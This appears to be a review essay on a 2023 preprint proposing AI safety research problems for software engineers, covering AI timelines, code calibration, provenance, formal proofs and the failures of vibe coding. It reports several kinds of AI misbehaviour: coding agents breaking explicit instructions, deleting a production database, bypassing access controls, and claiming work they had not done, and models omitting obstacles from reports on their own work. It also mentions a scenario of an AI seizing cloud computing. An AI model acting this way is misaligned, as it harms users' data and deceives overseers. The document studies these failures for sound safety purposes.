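# "AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers" (Gros, Devanbu and Yu, 2023)

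## What the paper argues and why it addresses software engineers

*AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers* is a four-page preprint by David Gros and Prem Devanbu of the University of California, Davis, and Zhou Yu, listed at Columbia University. They posted it on 28 April 2023 and last revised it on 31 August 2023. Software engineering (SE) research is the academic study of how people specify, write, test, maintain and use software. Gros, Devanbu and Yu ask SE researchers to work on problems that resemble their usual ones and whose solutions might also make far more capable AI safer.

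Gros and colleagues estimate that 33% of the papers at four large software engineering (SE) conferences in 2022 mentioned AI or machine learning in the title or abstract, up from 4% in 2012. Some of this work uses AI for SE tasks such as writing or repairing code (AI4SE), and some uses SE methods to build and test AI systems (SE4AI).

Gros, Devanbu and Yu use "AI safety" to mean avoiding harm from AI. They care most about AI that matches or exceeds humans in all domains, which they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. A code generator is an AI model that writes program code from a description or from surrounding code.

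The paper makes four conjectures about where software is going:

- Machines will write most source code.
- Testing and verification will become more valuable, because people will put less of their effort into implementation.
- Everyone will be a software engineer, in the sense that ordinary users will specify, test and deploy programs that they have "spoken" into existence.
- Software that AI writes will run in the most critical parts of society, such as finance, health care and warfare.

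Each conjecture comes with three research problems, which the authors call subproblems. They also name one "anti-problem", a research goal that looks like safety work but does not necessarily improve long-term safety.

The paper's list of subproblems rests on an argument whose parts are all in the paper but never set out in one place. It argues that HLMI may arrive within decades and, if misaligned, could be catastrophic, up to human extinction. Dangerous capability comes from machines that can form and carry out complex plans, and reasoning about code will probably be a key skill for that. SE researchers already have methods for making complex software behave as expected, which they could adapt to AI and to the code it writes. Most writing on long-term AI safety shares the claims about HLMI's arrival and the risk of catastrophe. The paper's choice of audience is explained by its claims about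 code and SE methods, which it covers in two short paragraphs.

### How soon HLMI might arrive

The paper relies on surveys of AI researchers to estimate when highly capable AI might arrive. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the first in 2016 and published it as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition Gros and colleagues repeat. A 2022 follow-up estimated a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059. The paper also cites other surveys and models to support a better-than-even chance of highly capable AI this century and a more than 20% chance within two decades.

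The 2059 date soon changed. In October 2023, two months after the preprint's last revision, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers the same question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The aggregate answer was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 figure, which they give as 2060. The forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier over the same period. Forecasts that change this much are hard to treat as measurements, but they do show which way informed opinion was moving.

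Some forecasts from late 2026 give much shorter timelines. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts rely heavily on one estimate from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a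 large speed-up by November below 4%. That could be a reason to revise forecasts sharply or to seek a second estimate.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and has a median of 2040 for full automation. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed in April and May 2026, expects an even longer wait. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a median year of 2050 if so. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047. AGI here covers only non-physical work, so it is a lower bar than HLMI.

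But panels like this have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it badly, and AI experts somewhat less badly.

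None of this settles a year. But the paper only needs "within decades", and the slowest of these medians is 24 years away.

### Whether misaligned HLMI could be catastrophic

Gros and colleagues summarize a standard argument for why advanced AI could be dangerous. They define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments. Very different goals share some sub-goals, such as getting resources and staying in operation, which is called instrumental convergence. So a very capable system whose goals differ from ours could do enormous damage without malice, much as people clear a forest without hating the animals in it. They add that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, might be fast, because human-level AI could automate AI research. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics probably allows for much greater intelligence. If takeoff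 is fast, there may be no second chance to make AI safe.

Gros, Devanbu and Yu give three cases as evidence that misalignment happens. Microsoft's Bing chatbot searched for a user's name and then threatened the user. Social media algorithms optimised for clicks in ways that harmed society. Code generators produced buggy code when they were capable of producing correct code. These cases show real gaps between intent and behaviour, but they don't show that a more capable system would seize resources or protect itself from shutdown. A sceptic will want an argument for that step. The paper has little room for one in four pages, and it mostly refers readers to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

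Since then some well-placed people have become more worried. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Among the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The sample leans towards concern, since Epoch AI likens these forecasters to junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the safety community. On the other side, current AI systems mostly seem pretty nice to people. Patel reports that a crux in Erdil's discussion with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was how much this tells us about later systems,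 which would far exceed humans in number and cognitive power. All of this is expert judgement and falls well short of demonstration, but it is enough to support the modest claim "could be catastrophic".

### Why code matters for dangerous capability

Here the paper offers one sentence of argument and one piece of evidence, GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. Copilot was the first product to bring neural networks with more than a billion parameters to several million users, ahead of anything in language, vision or reinforcement learning. That shows where the early market was, but not that skill with code leads to skill at planning.

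Three years later the claim looks much more convincing, mostly because of the link to AI research that the authors mention when discussing takeoff. AI researchers largely write and run code, so a model that can finish long programming tasks can help build its successor. METR measures coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, by how long a task can be (in human expert time) before their success rate falls below 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the record as 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's median forecast for the end of the year had been 3.4 hours.

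Forecasters now build their models around coding. The AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to prefer predicting the date from coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to engineers at AI companies. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is the most direct sign so far that the loop from coding to faster AI research has started.

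The November forecast extrapolates research taste as well as coding. Research taste is roughly the ability to choose good experiments, which is a different skill. Working programmers also disagree about the progress they see. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the claimed progress. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. It also remains unclear whether practice on code makes a model better at planning in general, or whether general capability improves both coding and planning. This may not matter much for the paper's purposes, because if machines first carry out long plans as coding agents, SE researchers are well placed to study them.

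### Whether software methods carry over to AI

The main objection to applying software engineering methods to machine learning (ML) predates the preprint. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that in typical software people write the control flow, the rules for what the program does next. In an ML model, an optimiser sets the control flow in weights that nobody can read. Developers test the model case by case, which gives limited assurance about the cases they didn't try. They can't make it error-free with short patches, and they struggle even to locate a fault because the model has no modules with clean boundaries. Hendrycks and colleagues note that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not generalise to software, and they expect software methods to fail on ML in the same way. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats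 the point but draws a softer conclusion, that some of software safety engineering does apply to AI but developers can't rely on it alone.

Gros and colleagues recommend *Unsolved Problems* to their readers but don't answer this objection from it. They could reasonably reply that the objection is about the model, while their claim also covers the code that the model writes. That code has explicit control flow, and an engineer can read it, test it, restrict its permissions or prove things about it, just as with code written by a person. Most of the twelve subproblems concern such programs or the people who depend on them.

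This reply supports long-term safety only if lessons about checking code carry over to AI plans and actions in general. A model that writes a correct program isn't necessarily aligned, and one whose code passes every check could still do harm through some action other than handing over code. Gros, Devanbu and Yu mostly write "might" and "could" at these points, which seems about right. The claim is weakest where SE techniques have to work on the model itself, as in the subproblem on ML reliability, because the objection applies directly there.

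*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that many technical fields within AI safety are examples of safety engineering, but that defining the whole discipline as a branch of safety engineering would exclude projects that a plainer definition, in terms of preventing harm, would include. Gros and colleagues use the plainer definition and don't need the narrower one. They also say explicitly that solving their subproblems would not solve alignment.

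### The sceptics

The paper takes three categories of scepticism from a survey by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and answers each very briefly.

Priorities objections hold that HLMI is too futuristic to matter beside other problems. The authors reply that timelines are shortening and that safety problems may take time to solve. The first point has aged very well. Hendrycks and colleagues offer better evidence for the second, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in development. But short timelines can also weaken the case for the paper's programme of patient academic work. If AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, a doctoral project that starts now will finish too late to help. The programme makes most sense on a timeline closer to Erdil's 2040.

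The paper groups three different beliefs under technical objections. Some people think HLMI is unattainable, and the authors answer that recent successes contradict them. That was an overstatement in April 2023, because a good chatbot doesn't refute a claim about machines that beat people at everything, but progress since then has made the answer much stronger. Others expect a trivial technical fix, and the authors say only that they are mistaken. Christiano's opinion would support the authors, since according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Still others think it is impossible to work on safety yet, and the authors offer the paper itself in reply. Twelve problems that a graduate student could start on are a fair answer, although a problem can be easy to start on and still irrelevant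 to HLMI.

The weakest reply is to "biased objections", the complaints that safety work will slow progress or reduce funding. The authors compare these to biased research on tobacco and pollutants, and add that the attitude is not sustainable as AI advances. This questions the objectors' motives without answering their complaint. Slower progress has real drawbacks, and the authors themselves see "huge upside" in automating software development, so they should have weighed those drawbacks against the benefits of safety work. Self-interest also explains less than the tobacco comparison implies. In a survey that Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

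### Two earlier agendas for machine learning researchers

Others had already tried this kind of recruitment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was written for ML researchers and illustrates five problems related to accidents with an office-cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster (side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It should behave correctly even when people can rarely check on it (scalable oversight), avoid experiments like putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and cope with a factory after learning in an office (distributional shift). *Unsolved Problems* is for the same audience and covers four broader areas, which are robustness, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which includes using ML against threats such as cyberattacks.

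The research in those agendas mostly involves changing the model or how it learns, whereas Gros and colleagues mostly ask what programmers, users and institutions can do without changing the code generator. There is some overlap, for example on calibration (how closely stated probabilities match the actual frequency of the predicted events), which *Unsolved Problems* covers under monitoring and Gros and colleagues include in the first of their twelve subproblems.

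The two papers also motivate their problems differently. Amodei and colleagues deliberately set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios led to speculative and imprecise discussion. Gros and colleagues mention human extinction in their introduction and want to break down what they call taboos around such talk at software engineering venues. They also go into much less depth. Amodei and colleagues work through candidate solutions and how each would fail. For example, a robot penalised for any difference between a room's present state and its starting state would also resist changes that anyone else makes. The 2023 paper gives each subproblem about a paragraph, usually with a few citations and seldom with a worked-out experiment.

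## Checking code that machines write

The paper's first conjecture is that machines will write most source code in languages like today's. Gros and colleagues specify such languages because, by the standards of the 1950s, machines already write most code. A compiler turns a few lines of a modern language into a long list of machine instructions. But a compiler translates instructions that a person has already made precise, whereas a code generator has to infer what the person meant and can get it wrong.

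### How much code machines write

The paper starts from a 2022 report by Google engineers that AI wrote about 3% of the company's new code. Gros and Devanbu (2025) note in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* that by early 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the figure at "well over 30%". It reached 50% that autumn and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). So the conjecture came true at Google within about three years of the 2022 report.

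The definition seems to have changed. The early 2025 number counted code with AI suggestions in it, while the 75% that Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* is code that AI generated and engineers approved. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Pichai no longer finds the percentage relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality. 龙, in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, covers an interview in which Pichai said that code output rose 30% in the four weeks after Google's developers got the Gemini 4 Argon model, while the rollback rate, the share of changes that engineers had to withdraw, fell by about a third. That is encouraging, though Pichai heads the company that sells the model.

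Nobody knows what share of code AI writes across the whole industry. The best estimate in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) comes from a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. The 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed people who did, estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

The second conjecture is that testing and verification will become more valuable. Tests always leave gaps, and today people hope that careful, skilled programmers cover them. There is less reason to hope for this when a machine writes the code. Gros and colleagues suggest tracking the change through studies of how developers spend their time. A 2019 study estimated that Microsoft developers spent 29% of their time on implementation and 19% on testing, reviewing and specification. If the conjecture is right, time should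 shift from implementation to the other three.

Kanchwala reports that Google's engineers increasingly review code instead of writing it. This fits, but the report doesn't measure how they spend their time. Time may also be the wrong measure, because if machines take over much of the testing too, verification could become far more valuable while people spend fewer hours on it.

### P1: Estimating whether code is right

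The first subproblem is to get reliable signs of uncertainty out of code generators, so that people know what to audit. A first step is to estimate accurately the probability that a given output is correct.

Even a good probability is easy to misuse. Gros and colleagues warn that accepting code as "99% likely to be right, good enough" makes a failure likely within hundreds of tries. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63% in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100) and 95% in 300. For a 99% chance that 100 outputs are all correct, each would need to be about 99.99% likely to be right. Real failures often aren't independent. A generator that misreads a date format may misread it everywhere. Failures then occur together, so a run with none is more likely.

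Besides the probability of an error, a reviewer needs to know how much harm it would do. The paper's example is that a 10% risk of over-counting the files in a directory is better than a 10% risk of deleting them all. Suppose a check takes five minutes. If a wrong count would take ten minutes to sort out, the expected loss from the 10% risk is one minute, so the check isn't worth making. But if someone would need 40 hours to rebuild the deleted files, the expected loss is four hours, and the check is worth making.

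It also helps to know which parts of the code are uncertain. Someone who asks for a button may not mention its colour, so the generator picks one. That choice is a guess, though not exactly an error, and a useful tool would mark the line or leave a blank for the user to fill in.

#### Measuring calibration

If a generator is well calibrated, about 70% of the outputs that it rates at 70% are right. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each output, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the code was right, 0 if it was wrong), and square the difference. The Brier score B is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

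B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The score alone can flatter a lazy forecaster. Someone in a rainforest who predicts a 95% chance of rain every day will score well without knowing anything about the weather. So researchers compare B with the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate r, the overall share of correct outputs. That reference score is r × (1 − r), and the skill score is the improvement over it:

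skill = (reference − B) / reference

Suppose 72 of 100 programs are correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of one benchmark in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024). The reference score is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. If a tool gives 60 of the programs a 90% chance of being correct and 54 of them are, and gives the other 40 a 45% chance and 18 are, its Brier score is 0.153 and its skill is about 0.24. A tool that gave all 100 programs a 99% chance would score 0.27, for a skill of −0.36, which is worse than giving every program the base rate of 72%.

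A perfect skill score is 1, but small positive values can be useful. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the website 538's World Cup match forecasts scored about 0.13. They also report expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. A low calibration error doesn't always indicate skill, because the lazy forecaster gets a perfect score of zero.

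#### What the follow-up studies found

Gros, Devanbu and their co-authors worked on this subproblem in the 2024 study, which tested whether a model's own probabilities predict correct code. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of code) it writes, and one simple measure of confidence is the average of these probabilities over the output. Among thousands of single-line completions with an average above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. Across tasks and models, the expected calibration error of such built-in measures ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

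This isn't very surprising, because the probability measures how likely this text is to come next, given the text the model learned from, and buggy code can look typical. An average can also hide one doubtful token among many safe ones. Spiess and colleagues got better results by asking GPT-3.5 to judge its own completions after showing it similar examples, which raised skill from about 0 to 0.15.

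Gros and Devanbu later asked which lines of code are doubtful. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5 Coder, attempt 1,775 programming problems with hidden tests. When a solution failed, stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. Lines changed in the smallest working repair counted as wrong, and the rest as right.

They then compared four ways to predict the wrong lines. One uses the token probabilities again. Another asks the model how confident it is in each line. A third, multisampling, has the model write five more versions and scores each token in the original by the share of versions that contain it, so a token that appears in three of the five gets 60%. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model as it processes the code. The probed model can differ from the one that wrote the code, and here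 it had only half a billion parameters, too few to solve most of the problems itself.

The table gives Gros and Devanbu's line-level skill scores for GPT-4o's code. "Rescaled" means they first used some labelled examples to correct general over- or underconfidence. RepoCod is the most realistic of their four datasets, with functions from popular GitHub projects.

| Method | All datasets, raw | All datasets, rescaled | RepoCod, rescaled |
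|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Asking the model | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Multisampling | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Small probe | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The probe's skill of about 0.2 suggests that a weak model can help supervise a stronger one. But its skill fell by more than half when it was trained only on the other three datasets (last column). Part of the pooled score may also come from recognising which dataset a program belongs to, because GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one dataset and 24% in RepoCod. Multisampling held up best on the realistic code, but it requires generating everything several times.

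The findings are also limited as evidence about very capable AI, because the researchers could label an error only if a stronger model could fix it or a reference solution existed. The largest dataset had no reference solutions, so they dropped the 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failures that a stronger model could not fix. These are presumably the hardest failures, and they most resemble the case that worries safety researchers, where no stronger model or person is available to check the work.

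#### Does the signal carry over to prose?

Gros, Devanbu and Yu hoped in 2023 that learning about uncertainty in code might generalise to other output, such as natural language or a robot's actions. Gros and Devanbu tested this for natural language. They took a probe trained only on code and ran it on 1,200 examples from a collection of true and false answers in prose. Given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the probe scores the correct one higher 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

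So some of the signal carries over. But the probabilities were overconfident, and even after rescaling on labelled prose the skill was only 0.07. That is above the weather service's minimum but well below what the same kind of probe achieves on familiar code. The probe also worked worse with activations from the model's later layers. This seems like modest evidence that code research can generalise, which is more than most of the paper's subproblems have. The errors were ordinary mistakes, though, so the result doesn't show whether such a probe would detect a model that was hiding something.

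#### Better calibration, same decisions

*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, October 2026) suggests that better calibration scores are not a sufficient goal on their own. The study covered seven models that classify code as defective or vulnerable, with 13 measures of uncertainty and three standard ways to correct them. It tested whether a team could use the corrected scores to decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a human expert. The corrections often improved calibration, but they did not reliably improve these decisions, and confident mistakes remained.

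This is partly because most such corrections stretch or squeeze the scores without changing their order. A team that has time to check only the 20% of predictions with the lowest scores will check the same ones before and after the correction. In the worked example above, the tool was perfectly calibrated, but 6 of the 60 programs it rated at 90% were wrong, and a team that accepted all 60 without checking them would ship those 6.

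These models have at most about 7 billion parameters and label code instead of writing it, so the numbers may not apply to current code generators, though the general lesson probably does. Work on P1 should report how many errors get past a reviewer who relies on the score, ideally weighted by severity.

### P2 and P3: Summaries and provenance

People can't read every line of a large machine-written program, so the goal of P2 is faithful summaries. Gros and colleagues want the summariser's failures to be anti-correlated with the code generator's, so that summaries are most dependable where the code is wrong. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious error and 10% of summaries are misleading. If the two are independent, 0.5% of changes have both a serious error and a misleading summary. With the same error rates, that share could be as high as 5%, if every bad change has a misleading summary,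 or as low as zero, if none does.

A model that writes code and then describes it can easily mislead the reader by accident, because a single misunderstanding of the request will make both the code and the description wrong. In November 2026 OpenAI reported a similar problem in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These omissions make a model's account least reliable when the reader most needs it. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce them, so at least some of the problem is easy to fix. A summary by a separate model might also help, but only if that model isn't prone to the same errors.

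P3 concerns provenance, a record of where code came from. Version control systems such as Git link each line to the person who committed it, which used to be a fair guide to who wrote it. Gros, Devanbu and Yu propose recording which tool generated the code, under what conditions (such as the prompt) and how someone audited it. If a generator later turns out to have a systematic flaw, a company with these records could find the affected code.

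The industry doesn't seem close to this. The Sonar survey that EconoTimes describes relied on people's estimates of how much of their code came from AI, which would be unnecessary if their repositories recorded it. Keeping such a record is also getting harder. Semafor reports that Google's engineers now supervise teams of autonomous agents, and when one agent instructs another, the prompt that produced a line of code may be several steps away from anything a person typed.

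### P4 and P5: Tests and checkable claims

A test states what a program should do in a form that a computer can check. For example, "Sort these names" leaves open what happens to duplicates, and a test that includes a duplicate settles it. P4 is to find code that is both important and uncertain, and to guide developers to express their intent for it as tests. This builds on P1, because marking doubtful lines shows where a test would be worth the effort.

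Gros and Devanbu's study defines intent as whatever the hidden tests require, and the extensive tests in RepoCod rejected 76% of GPT-4o's solutions. Without those tests, a developer would have had only plausible-looking code to judge. Spiess and colleagues point out that tests can also mislead, since a test set may be incomplete or wrong, and a "flaky" test can pass and then fail on the same code. A generator that writes its own tests may also build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. This is why P4 keeps the developer involved in saying what the code is for.

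P5 is instead about limiting what the code can do, whether or not it is correct. Operating systems already stop programs from using files, cameras or memory without permission. Gros and colleagues suggest that an AI system could attach specific claims to its code, such as that the code won't touch any files or will finish within a certain time, and that the operating system could enforce them.

The paper's historical example is proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient runs a small, simple checker on the proof before running the program. Checking the proof is mechanical, even though finding it may be very hard. The idea is unusually attractive for AI safety because the recipient doesn't have to trust the producer. A valid proof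 would hold even if a hostile system had written it, whereas a calibrated probability or an honest summary depends on some model working as intended.

The obstacle was always the amount of work needed to find proofs. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, as Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. This is the clearest progress on any of the six subproblems here.

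The proofs guarantee only the properties they state. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those bounds, this rules out a whole class of attacks, but a program without memory errors can still send money to the wrong account. Someone has to decide which properties matter and write them down correctly, and that becomes the hard part of the job when proofs are easy to produce. The proofs also cover only code, and whether anything similar could constrain an AI system's other actions depends on the paper's broader premise that software methods transfer.

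### P6: Finding vulnerabilities

The last of these subproblems is to build responsible tools that find, rank and repair security flaws. Such tools are dual-use because attackers can run them as easily as maintainers can. Gros and colleagues think security researchers mostly know this already, but software engineering researchers need to hear it because AI can make attacks much easier to scale.

How well the tools work depends heavily on the model. The seven models in Rathnasuriya and Yang correctly judged whether a C function was vulnerable about 60–64% of the time, compared with about 54% for always guessing the more common label. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the seven, found 52% of the vulnerable functions, and about 41% of its alarms were false. In ordinary software, where vulnerable functions are much rarer than in that dataset, most of its alarms would be false. Neither side would gain much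 from a tool like that. Larger models can do better. In Anthropic's project, Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and had to patch them before it could prove the libraries safe.

Gros, Devanbu and Yu still favour the research, for a reason specific to long-term safety. They worry about sudden changes that leave no time to intervene, such as an AI system breaking into cloud computing providers and taking vastly more computing power for itself. Fewer flaws in software make such a break-in harder. Better defences would also help stop someone from hacking an aligned AI system.

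This argument depends on timing, which the paper doesn't discuss. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a patch, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the patch. Faster detection therefore improves security if maintainers get the results first and patches spread quickly. For old software that nobody maintains, it may only help attackers. The paper doesn't define "responsible" either, but giving maintainers early access and withholding working exploits would be sensible first steps. Proofs like those in P5 carry less of this risk because a finished proof gives an attacker no flaw to exploit, although failed attempts can uncover flaws.

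## Non-expert users, critical systems and rules

The paper's third conjecture is that everyone will become a software engineer, and its fourth is that AI-written software will run in the most critical parts of society. Gros and colleagues compare the third conjecture to the history of computers, which only specialists operated in the 1950s but anyone with a phone operates now.

The six subproblems that come with these conjectures vary a lot in precision. Researchers could turn P7, P8 and P9 into experiments with measurable results. P10 covers a family of techniques, some of them well defined. P11 and P12 mostly name areas of concern.

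### People who build software without training

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompting an AI model and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites figures from Replit, a platform for building apps this way. Replit reports more than 40 million users, and its chief executive has said that 75% of them never write a line of code. In a survey of Russian vibe coding users by Bitrix24, a business software company, only 19% were developers and 29% rated their starting skill as zero, according to Российская газета's *Российские предприниматели начали писать софт без программистов* (2026). Both companies have an interest in the trend, but it is hard to doubt that more people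 without programming skills are building software.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows one such user, a woman trained in educational management with no programming background. During an online course she wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, tested it and got its bugs fixed. That is most of the work Gros and colleagues expect of ordinary users. One success shows that this is possible, not that it is typical. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) said that non-professionals would probably struggle to build complex software by prompting alone, and cited a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool. Models have improved since, so this may no longer be true.

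Training still helped in an experiment by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, who asked 100 students to build small web apps by prompting, without seeing the code. A human grader scored the results. Scores correlated with computer science achievement (r = 0.39) and writing skill (r = 0.29). Separately, these account for about 15% and 8% of the variation in scores, so people with neither could still do well.

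The conjecture looks weakest on testing. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers. Fawzy and colleagues call vibe coding "partially democratising" because it enables more people to make software than to evaluate it.

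### AI-written code in critical systems

There is less direct evidence for the fourth conjecture. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), written by clinicians who were early adopters, offers a framework for clinicians with no technical training. It reports that medical educators have already built interactive simulations without writing code, but a teaching simulation is far less critical than software that sets a patient's drug dose.

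Banks and armed forces seldom disclose who or what wrote their code, so the conjecture is difficult to check there, but indirect evidence supports it. AI generates most of Google's new code, and banks and hospitals run systems on Google's cloud. Critical services very probably rely on some AI-written code already, even at banks and hospitals that have never used a code generator.

### P7: Asking for precision where it matters

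Gros and colleagues imagine tools that mix precise programming languages with ambiguous natural ones and guide users towards precision where a misunderstanding could do serious harm.

Suppose a school secretary tells a trips app to "remove last year's pupils from the list". She might want to hide their names, or to delete their records, including medical forms and emergency contacts. She also hasn't said how to sort the names that remain. A tool could handle the request like this:

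1. Generate several programs for the same request.
2. Run each one on a copy of the data and compare what changed.
3. Where the results differ, estimate the cost of choosing wrongly.
4. Ask the secretary only if that expected cost is higher than the cost of a question.

Suppose a question takes her half a minute to answer. If the tool has a 50% chance of guessing the wrong sort order and she can fix it in 12 seconds, guessing loses her 6 seconds on average, so the tool should guess. Now suppose the tool estimates a 90% chance that she wants the records deleted. If it is wrong, collecting the forms again will take ten hours, so deleting without asking loses an hour on average. The estimate would have to be above 99.9% before skipping the question made sense. The tool could also hide the names now and delete the records in 30 days unless she objects, which removes most of the danger.

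This version of P7 is precise enough to solve, or at least to make progress on. Researchers could count how many harmful misreadings a tool lets through for a given number of questions. But the method fails if every generated program shares the same wrong reading, and a copy of the data won't reveal every cost. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data without checking the data's size or the prices. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. To ask the right question, the agent would have needed to look up the price first.

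Clearer language also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Another developer in the same study told an agent not to modify any existing code, but it changed a configuration file anyway, so the system failed to start. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) reports that a Replit user repeated an instruction eleven times in capitals before the agent deleted a production database. For prohibitions like these, enforced permissions are a better remedy than clearer wording.

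### P8: Teaching people how the tools fail

Al Hasan and Biswas provide the most useful catalogue so far of failure modes to teach. They collected 16,586 issues, mostly bug reports and complaints, from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, leaving 789. Human reviewers then confirmed 547 incidents where a tool caused harm during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Before dividing up the work, the two additional annotators matched the lead author's labels almost perfectly on test sets (Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement).

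An incident could have several labels. The most common were:

| Failure | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroying data, code or files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claiming, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |

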